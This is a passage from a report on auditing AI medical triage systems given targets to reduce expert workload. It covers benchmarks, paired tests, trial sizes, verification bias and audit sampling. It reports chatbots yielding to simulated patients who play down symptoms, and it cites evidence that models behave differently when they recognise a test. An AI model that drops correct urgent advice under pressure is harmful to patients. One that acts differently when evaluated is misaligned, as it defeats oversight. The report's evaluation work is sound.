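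Models can also make too few referrals when nobody has asked them to save time. *Dental-TriageBench* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the complaints and X-rays of 246 real dental patients and asked which kinds of treatment each patient needed. Nearly four in five patients needed referrals in more than one area of dentistry. Averaged over eight areas, junior dentists identified 61% of the referrals that senior dentists considered necessary, and the best model identified 49%.

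### Simulated conversations

Patients seldom give all the important facts in one message. Dutch call handlers missed urgent cases because they did not ask about the fact that mattered, and a chatbot can make the same mistake. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) compared models with three expert clinicians on 50 simulated triage conversations. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.93 and the best model scored 0.30. The clinicians waited for later answers before settling on a level of urgency, while the models relied too heavily on the first complaint.

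A system that decides too early can also make needless referrals. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patients' information in stages and told them to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, and they often recommended care instead. A supplier could safely reduce these referrals by making the system ask better questions.

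Patients can talk a chatbot out of a correct decision. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people in India, South Africa and Kenya use on WhatsApp. A language model played the patient for up to ten turns, writing in the languages and style of real users, and sometimes played down the symptoms without adding new medical facts. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but then stopped treating them as urgent. One agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis. Another told a woman 32 weeks pregnant that reduced movements of the baby "can be normal".

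Mittal and colleagues looked for failures in deliberately difficult conversations, so their examples do not show how often real patients receive such advice. Some of the team work for UserTrace, the company behind the simulator. Still, the failure matters for a service with a load target, because a patient who wants to avoid a hospital visit and a buyer who doesn't want to pay for it both push for fewer referrals.

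*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested three models on 150 children's cases in which a simulated caregiver pressed for unsuitable care. Telling the models to treat the patient as the main beneficiary made them give in less, but only in some settings, and they still gave in often.

Sending a system's uncertain cases to an expert helps catch its errors only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In older results, stated confidence was a poor guide to errors. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and it did not predict whether the answer to a given case was right. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they missed and in nearly every other case.

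Some newer models are less confident when they make serious mistakes. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) built 4,041 conversations from the records of real emergency department visits and asked models to rate the urgency of each on a five-point scale. It counted an error as severe if a model gave one of the two lowest ratings to a patient whom the hospital had given one of the two highest. Most of the models that made enough severe errors to analyse were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident. That is encouraging, but a buyer cannot tell from a difference in averages how many misses a confidence limit would catch or how many extra referrals it would cause. The buyer can find out by trying several limits on its own cases.

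### Why the results conflict

| Test | What counts as an error | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, asthma and ketoacidosis | Anything below "emergency department now" | 52% |
| ChatGPT Health, four textbook emergencies | Anything below "emergency department now" | 0% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 chatbots | Anything below "immediate assessment" | 5.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | Any rating below the hospital's, at any urgency | 37% |
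| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 | Any rating below the hospital's, at any urgency | 41% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 include patients whom the hospital rated as moderately urgent and the model rated one step lower, so they don't show that newer models miss two in five emergencies. The hospital's rating can also be wrong. The two rows on ChatGPT Health show how much the results depend on which illnesses are tested, even with the same product and scale.

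Models also differ in the level of confidence at which they start to recommend emergency care. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated this threshold from the ability to recognise an emergency. They asked each model how likely it was that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, what the patient should do. They then compared the answers to work out the threshold the model was in effect using.

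Yamin and colleagues tested models on the cases from the ChatGPT Health study. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the models gave the emergency the higher probability of being an emergency 95–99% of the time. Yet ChatGPT Health had sent only 48% of emergencies to hospital, along with about 10% of other patients, while the other model families sent 94–100% of emergencies and 12–28% of other patients. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's failure came from requiring too high a probability before it recommended hospital, rather than from a lack of medical knowledge. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50% with no increase in needless visits.

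The threshold does not explain all the missed emergencies, because ChatGPT Health found fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of needless visits. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the product, and the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available, so nobody outside the company can check whether those instructions raised the threshold.

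Weilnhammer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about psychiatric cases. The chatbots they tested ranked patients by urgency in much the same order but set different thresholds between urgency levels. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-refer more. If thresholds explain so much of the difference between models, an instruction to spare experts could do a lot of harm even if the model still recognises illness just as well.

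### A paired test of the load target

None of these medical triage tests measured how a model behaves when it has a load target, so a low error rate in them is weak evidence about a system instructed to keep patients away from doctors.

A paired test would show whether telling the system to spare experts makes it refer too few cases. The tester runs the same cases through the system twice, once with its ordinary instructions and once with an added instruction to spare experts. Experts who have not seen either set of answers decide which cases needed a referral. The tester then counts how many decisions changed from referring to not referring, and how many changed the other way.

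There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. Yamin and colleagues came closest. They ran 1,248 cases with no stated priority and again with seven statements of how bad a missed emergency is compared with a needless visit, from 100 times as bad to one-hundredth as bad. Models generally sent fewer patients to hospital when told that needless visits were worse. But few buyers would tell a system that a missed emergency matters less than a needless visit. They are more likely to write that clinicians are overstretched and that the system should avoid unnecessary referrals. The effect of that wording is unknown.

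How closely a system follows stated priorities probably depends on the model, so a buyer cannot assume that a result for one model will hold for another. GPT-5.4 followed the priorities closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the intended direction but less than instructed, and GPT-5-mini hardly adjusted when it answered without first reasoning through the case.

Two other studies supply parts of the method. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* added one instruction and kept the model, the opening messages and the grading the same. This is the right design, although the instruction was meant to protect patients. Gabriel and Olawuyi considered hospitals near capacity only in the scoring, so their results do not show what a model does when told that the hospital is crowded.

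Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases through a triage system, and 200 of those cases need an expert. With its ordinary instructions, the system refers 160 of the 200, much like the one in this report's running example.

| | Needed an expert | Did not need an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Referred both times | 148 | 76 |
| Referred normally, closed when told to spare experts | 12 | 34 |
| Closed normally, referred when told to spare experts | 2 | 2 |
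| Closed both times | 38 | 688 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

Among the people who needed an expert, 12 decisions changed for the worse and 2 for the better, so the instruction added 10 misses and raised the miss rate from 20% to 25%. If the instruction had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. This calculation uses only the decisions that changed, so a paired test can detect an effect with far fewer cases than a comparison of two separate groups.

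The instruction also prevented 32 needless referrals. Whether that justifies the extra misses depends on how common need is in the real service. In the test, referrals fell by 42, including 10 that were needed. If each review takes expert time worth 8 and each miss does 200 in harm, as in the earlier examples, the instruction saves 336 and does 2,000 in harm. But the proportion of people in need is ten times higher in the test than in the service. Among 10,000 people in the service, 200 of them in need, the same rates would mean 10 extra misses and 402 fewer referrals. The saving would be 3,216, which exceeds the harm, provided the experts spend the freed time on work worth that much. The buyer should therefore state the effect on each group separately and then reweight the results to match the service's mix. A cap on the miss rate might still rule out the instruction.

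Models can give different answers to the same case, so the tester should also run the ordinary instructions twice to see how many decisions change by chance. The test should include many borderline cases, because a load instruction might not change the decision about a stroke but might affect patients whose danger is less obvious. In the ChatGPT Health study, 13% of ratings in borderline cases changed when a remark meant to sway the model's judgement was added, compared with 3% without it. The remark had no significant effect on clear cases. The tester should also try several wordings of the load instruction, including a numerical goal such as referring no more than 12% of requests.

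Some targets for reducing experts' workload don't appear in the system's instructions. Instead, the supplier may train the model to refer fewer cases, or raise the referral threshold in separate software. The tester then has to compare the version built to meet the target with the version from before the target was set, so the buyer's contract should guarantee access to both.

### Silent running and early use

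Silent running tests the system on real patients instead of invented ones. Experts assess every request, whatever the system decided, which avoids *verification bias*, the error that comes from checking mainly the requests that were referred. If 200 of 10,000 requests needed an expert and the system would have referred 160 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

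The period before experts are withdrawn is also the best time to run the paired test. The buyer can run two copies of the system on the same real requests, one with the load target and one without, without affecting any patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise a test, and they are less likely to recognise one when the requests are real.

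*Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage* compared the Visiba Triage tool's ratings with those of GPs for 649 British general practice patients who asked for same-day appointments between January and June 2024. The tool and the GPs agreed on 84% of patients on an eight-level urgency scale. When they disagreed, the tool usually gave the higher rating. The GPs reclassified none of the tool's non-urgent patients as emergencies.

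This result is reassuring about common, large errors, but the study is too small to rule out rare ones. When a test finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The tool must have rated only some of the 649 patients non-urgent, so the limit here is above 4.6 per 1,000 patients rated non-urgent. The study also used the GPs' ratings as the standard, so it would not have counted emergencies that both the GP and the tool missed. Only later hospital and death records could reveal those.

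Silent running cannot show what happens once people act on the system's decisions. A patient who gets self-care advice may ignore it and go to hospital, or may follow it and never ask again. Nurses may change their own ratings when they see the software's.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared visits before and after hospitals gave triage nurses software that recommends a level of urgency. With the software, nurses rated more patients as low urgency, yet they also identified more of the patients who turned out to need critical care. If they had only raised their threshold for rating a patient as urgent, they would have identified fewer of these patients. The software seems to have helped them distinguish urgent patients from less urgent ones.

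Other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement, since the study had no randomised comparison. The software also did not close any requests. Every patient was already in the building, a nurse made the final decision, and a patient rated too low would still be seen eventually. A service that sends people home without an expert's judgement needs stronger evidence than this study provides.

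### A trial that counted missed disease

The best example of such evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to a system in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

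In The Lancet Digital Health in 2025, the researchers reported the workload and the number of cancers found. In The Lancet in January 2026, they reported how many women were diagnosed with cancer between that screening and the next, or within two years.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
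| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Radiologists' readings fell by 44%, and screening found more cancers. Finding more cancers would not alone have shown that the change was safe, because some cancers found at screening grow too slowly to ever harm the woman. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better measure of missed disease, because women usually discover them through symptoms, so their number does not depend on which scans the AI marked as suspicious.

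The researchers decided in advance to accept at most a 20% higher rate of cancers between screenings with the new system. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the system passed. The trial does not prove that AI reduced these cancers, since the margin includes the possibility of no change, but it makes a large increase unlikely.

A triage service could copy most of this design. It would randomly assign people to its current arrangements or to the AI system, record how much expert time each group used, and count serious outcomes, such as emergency admissions and deaths, among everyone, including people whose requests the system closed. This trial would measure the combined effect of the AI system and its load target. To measure the target's effect separately, the service would have to use the same AI system for both groups and apply the target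 to only one.

MASAI's result does not transfer to a system that closes requests, so it does not support removing experts altogether. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the AI replaced at most a second opinion. The trial also used only one AI product, in a well-organised national programme.

### How large the trial has to be

Misses are rare, so a trial has to be large to show that they have not become more common. Let p be the present rate of misses per person and d the largest increase the buyer would tolerate. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

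n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

With 1.96 in the formula, a system that truly increases misses by d has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. With 0.84, a system that adds no misses has an 80% chance of passing. If there are 2 misses per 1,000 people and the tolerated rise is 1 per 1,000, n is about 31,300.

| Misses now, per 1,000 people | Tolerated rise, per 1,000 | People in each group |
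|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 31,300 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 125,300 |
| 4 | 1 | 62,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 15,600 |

Halving the tolerated rise in misses quadruples the size of the trial. A buyer could save money by tolerating a larger rise, but even a rise from 2 to 3 misses per 1,000 users is a 50% increase, and it would mean 1,000 more misses in a service with a million users.

In the first row, each group should have about 63 misses. If the comparison group has exactly 63, the AI group can have at most 71. With more than that, the margin of error would include the limit and the system would fail. In a pilot with 1,000 people in each group, the expected number of misses is only two per group. If there were two in the comparison group and four in the AI group, the supplier could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the AI system might have doubled the miss rate.

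These figures assume that the trial assigns people individually. Assigning whole GP practices is often easier, but patients at one practice tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. The trial then needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many people, where m is the number of people per practice and ρ measures how alike outcomes are within a practice. With 1,000 people per practice and a ρ of only 0.001, the trial has to double to about 62,600 people in each group.

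A trial this large would be too big for any single practice, but a national service could run it. Two groups of 62,600 would together be about 1.5% of the online requests that English GP practices received in October 2025. The main difficulty would be keeping the system unchanged for long enough, because suppliers may update their models every few months. The buyer could repeat the written cases and the paired test, which take days, after minor updates, and run a new trial only after updates that alter many decisions.

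## Counting missed cases after launch

Once experts stop seeing the requests the system closes, nobody routinely learns which of those were misses. In the running example, experts record whether each of the 1,500 people the system refers needed an expert, but nobody records this for the other 8,500. The service can look for misses by having experts check some of the closed requests, or by looking for signs of harm in what happened to people afterwards.

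### Why a service's own records look too good

Suppose 300 of the 8,500 people insist on seeing an expert anyway, and 10 of them turn out to need one. The records now include 170 people in need, of whom the system referred 160, so its sensitivity appears to be 94%. The true figure is 80%, because another 30 people in need never saw an expert. This is verification bias, which typically makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*.

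If experts have checked some of the closed requests, statisticians can correct for the unchecked ones. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of a cancer scan with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if these patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, and about 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan then caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

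The corrected figure depends heavily on those five patients. If the biopsies had found two cancers after a normal scan, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a swab test for cervical cancer. The test's corrected sensitivity was 100% because the researchers had found no missed cases, and one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

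The correction also assumes that the 40 patients were typical. A doctor may order a biopsy after a normal scan because something else about the patient is worrying, in which case the correction would overstate the misses. If the person choosing the cases knows things that aren't in the records, researchers may be able to calculate only a range of possible values, as in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the closed requests at random.

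Records of referred requests cannot replace such a check, however many there are. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that these records put no useful upper limit on the number of misses, so as far as they show, all 8,500 closed requests could be misses.

### How retraining can make a miss permanent

Developers who train a system on these records face the same gap, which they call *selective labels*. They know the right answer only for the cases that someone chose to examine. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes this gap at a child-protection hotline, where the outcome is known only for calls that staff decide to take further.

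Suppose that 5% of people who report a certain mix of symptoms need an expert. This is above the 4% referral threshold, so the system should refer them all. It refers the first ten, and there is a 60% chance that none of them needs an expert. If that happens, the system estimates the need in this group at close to zero and closes every later request of this kind. No expert sees those requests, so nothing corrects the estimate. If the developers also record closed requests as not needing an expert, each round of retraining reinforces the error.

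Saketos and colleagues observed this in their tests of language models. One version relied only on its average accuracy so far. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics questions, it referred between 15% and 31% of the questions, and its excess loss ranged from 11 to 10,658. The runs that referred less generally did worse. The version that avoided this problem used a worst-case estimate for each kind of answer until experts had checked enough answers of that kind.

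A load target can make the trap more likely, because fewer referrals give the system fewer expert answers to learn from. In a simulation by Saketos and colleagues, raising the penalty for keeping questions waiting reduced the number of expert answers in 50,000 rounds from about 25,000 to 11,000.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a system trained without the right answers for a group of people has to base its predictions for them on other groups. Those predictions can be worse than chance. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) which emergency patients needed a blocked artery opened or bypassed. They could train only on patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive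 heart test. Among those patients, the models scored someone who needed the procedure above someone who did not 74–77% of the time.

The researchers then applied the models to about 43,000 patients who had not been tested. This time they compared the scores of patients who had a major heart problem within 30 days with the scores of those who didn't. The patient with the heart problem had the higher score in only 38–48% of comparisons, while chance would give 50%.

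Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal ECG gets the test only if something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill, so the models learned to treat a normal ECG as a danger sign. The two groups' results are not fully comparable, because major heart problems are only a rough sign of missed disease. But models trained on kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG ranked the same untested patients correctly 68–71% of the time, which supports the explanation.

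A triage system could fail in the same way if staff sometimes overrule it and refer people based on information the software doesn't have. Good results on referred requests would then be no evidence that the system is closing the right requests.

### Auditing a random sample

In a *random audit*, experts review a random sample of closed requests. Suppose they review 600 of the 8,500 and find 3 misses, or 0.5%. At that rate, there would be about 43 misses in total. Experts already know that 160 of the referred people needed them, so the estimated miss rate is 43 out of 203, or 21%, close to the true 20%.

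The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on three cases. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the sample, runs from about 9 to 124 misses, or a miss rate of 5% to 44%, so the service could be very good or very bad. Even if the audit found no misses, the true rate could still be about 3/600, or 0.5%, which again means 43 misses. The supplier could announce that an audit of 600 cases had found no errors, although the system might be missing one in five people who needed an expert.

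To show with 95% confidence that the 8,500 closed requests contain no more than 10 misses, experts would have to check about 2,030 of them and find none. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the number as

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)),

where N is the number of closed requests and m is the smallest number of misses that the audit has to rule out, here 11. They also prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about where the misses are.

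Larger services can check a smaller share of their closed requests. With 85,000 closed requests and a limit of 100 misses, experts would have to check about 2,500, or 3% of the total instead of 24%. This matters because audits use the same scarce time that the system is meant to save. In the running example, 600 reviews take 40% as much expert time as all the referrals. A single GP practice could hardly spare that time, but many practices with the same system and threshold could share one audit.

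Lawyers have long used such audits when software sorts documents for a court case. They sample the documents that the software discarded and call the share that are relevant *elusion*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes their "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin would be too wide to be useful for rare misses, since two percent of 8,500 requests is 170, more than four times the true number of misses.

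The experts' own mistakes also matter more when misses are rare. If they wrongly judged 0.5% of harmless requests to need an expert, an audit of 600 would report three misses that never happened. If they recognised 80% of real needs, as the nurses in north-west England did, they would overlook one miss in five. A second expert should therefore check each apparent miss and some of the other requests. The reviewers should see only the information in the request at the time, so that knowing about a later heart attack does not influence their judgement. They should review requests soon after the system closes them, while there is still time to ring the person back.

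After a service uses a sample to adjust the system, it needs a fresh sample to show that the adjustment worked, because the new version will do well on the misses that its developers have already seen.

### Sampling where misses are more likely

Suppose the service receives 10,000 requests a month and audits 600 closed ones each month. After a year, experts have checked 7,200 of 102,000 closed requests and found about 34 misses. This implies about 480 misses in total, with an interval of roughly 330 to 640, which corresponds to a miss rate of 15% to 25%.

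The auditors can narrow this interval without adding reviews if they draw more of their sample from requests that came close to a referral. Suppose a second model scores all the closed requests, and the 12,000 highest-scoring requests contain three-quarters of the misses.

| | Closed requests | Reviewed | Misses found | Each review stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 12,000 | 2,800 | 84 | 4.3 requests | 360 |
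| All others | 90,000 | 4,400 | 6 | 20.5 requests | 123 |
| Total | 102,000 | 7,200 | 90 | | 483 |

The audit deliberately sampled more heavily where misses were common, so it would greatly overestimate them without the weights in the fifth column. The weighted interval is about 370 to 600 missed cases, or a miss rate of 16% to 24%. A simple random sample would need about 12,000 reviews to be as precise.

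The auditors should not concentrate too many of their reviews near the threshold. If they did 90% of them there, the interval would be more than 1.5 times as wide as with simple random sampling, because each miss they found among the other 90,000 requests would represent 125 requests. If the system did not recognise a condition at all, its misses would also be among those 90,000.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tested this kind of sampling on comments in six Reddit forums. People had to label 15–42% fewer comments than with random sampling to get the same precision. A poor scoring model makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because people still make every judgement. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation in which sampling 60 cases from each of ten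 score bands reduced the spread of sensitivity estimates from 3.4 to 1.4 percentage points.

If real cases are rare, this method will still find few of them. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) expected few real violations, so it sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases. It still struggled to reach its goal of 100 confirmed violations, and its estimates of sensitivity had wide intervals.

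### What platforms measure instead

Social media companies can estimate the prevalence of content that breaks their rules without relying on users' reports. A company takes a random sample of the content that users viewed, and people label which items broke the rules. This can reveal harmful posts that nobody reported. Facebook, YouTube and Snap published such figures in 2023, according to Wei and colleagues.

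Prevalence gives most weight to posts that many people see. Suppose a platform has left up ten hateful posts with 100,000 views each and 990 abusive posts with ten views each. Removing the ten popular posts cuts views of harmful content by 99%, but the other 990 posts remain, along with any reports from the people targeted in them.

The measure also requires more labelling when violations are rare. To estimate a prevalence of 1% to within a fifth of its value, a company needs to label about 9,500 randomly chosen items. It needs about 96,000 at 0.1%, and would need about 192,000 at Facebook's reported 0.05%. The labelled sample can be too small to show results for individual languages.

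A company that knows how many harmful posts it removed and how many remain can calculate its miss rate. Wei and colleagues did this for personal attacks in the six Reddit forums in December 2022. Moderators removed at most 10% of the attacks in the politics forum and at most 84% in the legal advice forum. The true shares may be lower because the researchers counted every removed comment as an attack, and moderators of the legal advice forum also remove many comments for being off topic. The calculation needs counts of posts, so it doesn't work with a published prevalence based on views.

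A platform should review a sample of its closed reports to learn how many it closed wrongly. It already has a reason to check them, because it can become liable under European law if it does not act quickly on a report of illegal content.

### Repeat contact, later care and complaints

Services can also look for missed cases in records that they or others already keep. This takes little expert time, but each kind of record leaves some people out.

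| Signal | Misses it can reveal | Misses it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact | People who still want help | People who give up, go elsewhere or become too ill to ask |
| Emergency care or death | Serious harm, even if nobody complains | Pain, delay and illnesses that pass without treatment |
| Complaints | Failures that people recognise, often in detail | Harm that people do not connect with the service |
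| Appeals | Decisions that someone reverses | Wrong decisions that nobody contests |

These signals also pick up people whose cases were not missed. *Safety, Appropriateness and Acceptability of Ambulance Telephone Advice* (Coster, 2022) examined ambulance calls in England that nurses or paramedics had closed with telephone advice. It linked 2,521 of the patients to records of the next three days and found no emergency visit, hospital admission or death for 60% of them. But some callers had been told to make their own way to an emergency department, so a later visit could mean they had followed good advice.

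The results also depended on how Coster calculated them. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of patients were admitted to hospital, and between 7.6% and 32.2% contacted the ambulance service again. The upper figures are about four times the lower ones, probably because she could not link many calls to other records. A service that treats every unlinked patient as safe would report the lower figures.

Combining expert judgements for referred people with hospital records for everyone else mixes two definitions of need, which can bias the estimate in either direction. It is better to use hospital records to choose which requests experts review. Experts could check every closed request that was followed by an emergency admission within three days, along with a random sample of the rest. Weighting the results to account for this sampling would then give an estimate that includes people who never came back.

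### What appeals can show

Appeals give a range for the share of denials that a second look would reverse. In the Inspector General's figures for nursing facilities, patients appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals, so 17.1% of all denials were reversed (0.18 × 0.95). The share that a second look would reverse is therefore between 17.1%, if none of the other 82% would have been reversed on appeal, and 99.1%, if all of them would have been.

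The range is narrower if we assume that patients who did not appeal had weaker cases on average than those who did. The upper limit is then 95%. But some people with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know that they can.

The ranges also show why overturn rates are a poor way to compare decisions. Patients appealed 31% of rehabilitation hospital denials and won 43% of those appeals, so the share of all denials that were or would have been reversed is between 13% and 82%. This range overlaps almost entirely with the one for nursing facilities, despite the much lower overturn rate.

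A small audit narrows the range much more than any assumption about who appeals. Suppose independent clinicians review 200 randomly chosen denials that nobody appealed and would reverse 40 of them, or 20%. The share of all denials that should be reversed is then the 17.1% reversed on appeal plus a fifth of the 82% that nobody appealed, or 33.5%, with an interval of about 29% to 38%. The clinicians should also record whether the original file was enough to approve the request, because a reversal on appeal may reflect new evidence from the patient's doctor rather than a careless first decision.

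### Separating the load target from ordinary error

If an audit finds more misses than last year's, the supplier may have raised the referral threshold to meet a load target, or the model may have become less accurate, for example because patients now describe their symptoms differently. Needless referrals would fall in the first case and rise in the second, so counting them too can help distinguish the causes.

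| | Before | Higher threshold | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Misses | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Needless referrals | 1,340 | 1,055 | 1,355 |

To measure both missed cases and needless referrals, experts should judge a mix of referred and closed requests without knowing what the system decided. If misses rise while needless referrals fall, the system has probably become stricter about referring. If both rise, it has probably become worse at recognising need. The system can change in both ways at once, and a change in how many callers are seriously ill can also alter the counts, so this comparison is only a first indication.

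A more direct method is to continue the paired test from before launch on real requests, running one copy of the system with the load target and one without it. In the example, the copy without the target refers 300 requests that the other copy closes. Experts who review those 300 will find the 15 extra misses. They do not need to check requests that both copies close, because the target did not affect those.

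Comparing two separate groups of closed requests would take far more expert time than the two-copy method. Experts would have to review about 36,000 closed requests in each group to detect a rise from 4.7 to 6.25 misses per 1,000. The two-copy method therefore makes it practical for even a fairly small service to measure a load target's effect.

Some systems refer fewer requests at busy times, which can be right when the queue is long. Comparing busy and quiet hours can mislead, because different people call at different times of day. Auditors can instead rerun requests from a quiet hour as though the queue were long. If the estimated probability of need falls, the system is reporting a staff shortage as lower medical need. If only the referral threshold changes, the buyer can check whether it agreed to that.

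A small change to a penalty setting can act as an unannounced load target. In one of Saketos and colleagues' simulations, a higher penalty for keeping questions waiting cut referrals from 50% to 23%, and the share of correct answers fell from 91% to 81%. Auditors should track the threshold over time and compare any changes with the dates of new targets, budget cuts and contract renewals. A supplier could also reduce referrals by lowering the scores while keeping the stated threshold at 4%. To catch this, auditors can run a fixed set of a few hundred old requests through the system every week and count how many it refers. They can also check whether about 4% of the requests it scores at 4% need an expert.

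A service introducing a load target at many sites can stagger the start dates in a random order and compare the sites that have started with those still waiting. Suppose misses rise from 4.0 to 5.8 per 1,000 requests at sites with the target, and from 4.0 to 4.3 at sites still waiting for it. The target's estimated effect is 1.5 extra misses per 1,000 requests, because the other 0.3 would probably have happened anyway. Unlike the two-copy method, this estimate includes the effects of changes in how staff and patients behave. If randomisation isn't possible, Alamoudi and colleagues suggest following outcomes over time at the sites that change and at similar sites that don't. They warn that winter demand, other changes during the launch and staff who work at more than one site can distort the comparison.

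### Differences between groups

Because an average can hide poor results in one group, Alamoudi and colleagues propose publishing sensitivity for each group, and for combinations such as ethnicity and deprivation. They suggest an investigation if any group's sensitivity is below 80% or the gap between groups is more than five percentage points. Their invented example has these figures:

| | In need of urgent care | Recognised | Sensitivity |
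|---|---|---|---|
| White, least deprived | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| White, most deprived | 180 | 150 | 83% |
| Minority ethnicity, least deprived | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Minority ethnicity, most deprived | 80 | 55 | 69% |

The 21-point gap between the first and last groups is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The seven-point gap between the first two exceeds the proposed limit, but it could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a real difference between 80% and 85% would take about 900 people in need in each group, even if the service knew the truth about all of them. At the running example's rate of need, that means about 45,000 requests per group.

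A random audit of the whole service will contain few people from small groups, so the auditors should sample each group separately and pool the results over a year or across services. The service should not leave a group out of the published results just because its numbers are small, since a wide interval at least shows readers that the service does not know how well the system works for those people. Reviewers have to be fluent in the language of the request, or they may overlook the same needs as the software.

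### What to publish and how often

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, every six months for the largest platforms and every year for others. The wording lets them choose a flattering measure, such as overall accuracy. Wei and colleagues built a crude keyword filter for toxic comments that classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

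A service should publish referrals and misses together, because reducing either can increase the other. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) combines three measures: the share of cases that people review, the share of true cases that the system lets go, and the share of true cases among all the cases it lets go. How often a service should audit depends on how quickly the system changes and how long it takes to collect enough misses. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which describes software that classifies attitudes to homelessness for city officials, calls for a new audit after every change to the model or its instructions, and at least every quarter if the results feed public dashboards.

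| What to publish | How often |
|---|---|
| Requests referred, closed and abandoned | Monthly |
| Threshold, load target and system version | Monthly, and at every change |
| Miss rate and misses per 1,000 closed requests, with intervals and the number audited | Quarterly, using the past year's audits |
| Needless referrals, as judged by experts unaware of the system's decision | Quarterly |
| Extra misses caused by the load target, from running both versions | Quarterly, and at every change |
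| Share of decisions appealed and share overturned | Quarterly |
| Emergency admissions and deaths after a closed request | Every six months |
| Miss rate by language and patient group, with intervals | Yearly |

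## Correcting a system that refers too few

If an audit shows that a system misses more people than its stated standard allows, it makes sense to change the referral threshold first. The buyer can do that in a day, whereas new rules and routes take months to set up and new experts may take years to train. Some services, however, will not meet their standard without more experts.

### Lowering the threshold to keep misses under a limit

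In the running example, lowering the threshold from 4% to 1% prevents 20 of the 40 misses and adds 1,000 reviews, or 50 for each miss prevented. If the buyer has promised a miss rate of at most 5%, the threshold has to be lower still, and the buyer needs a way to find the right one.

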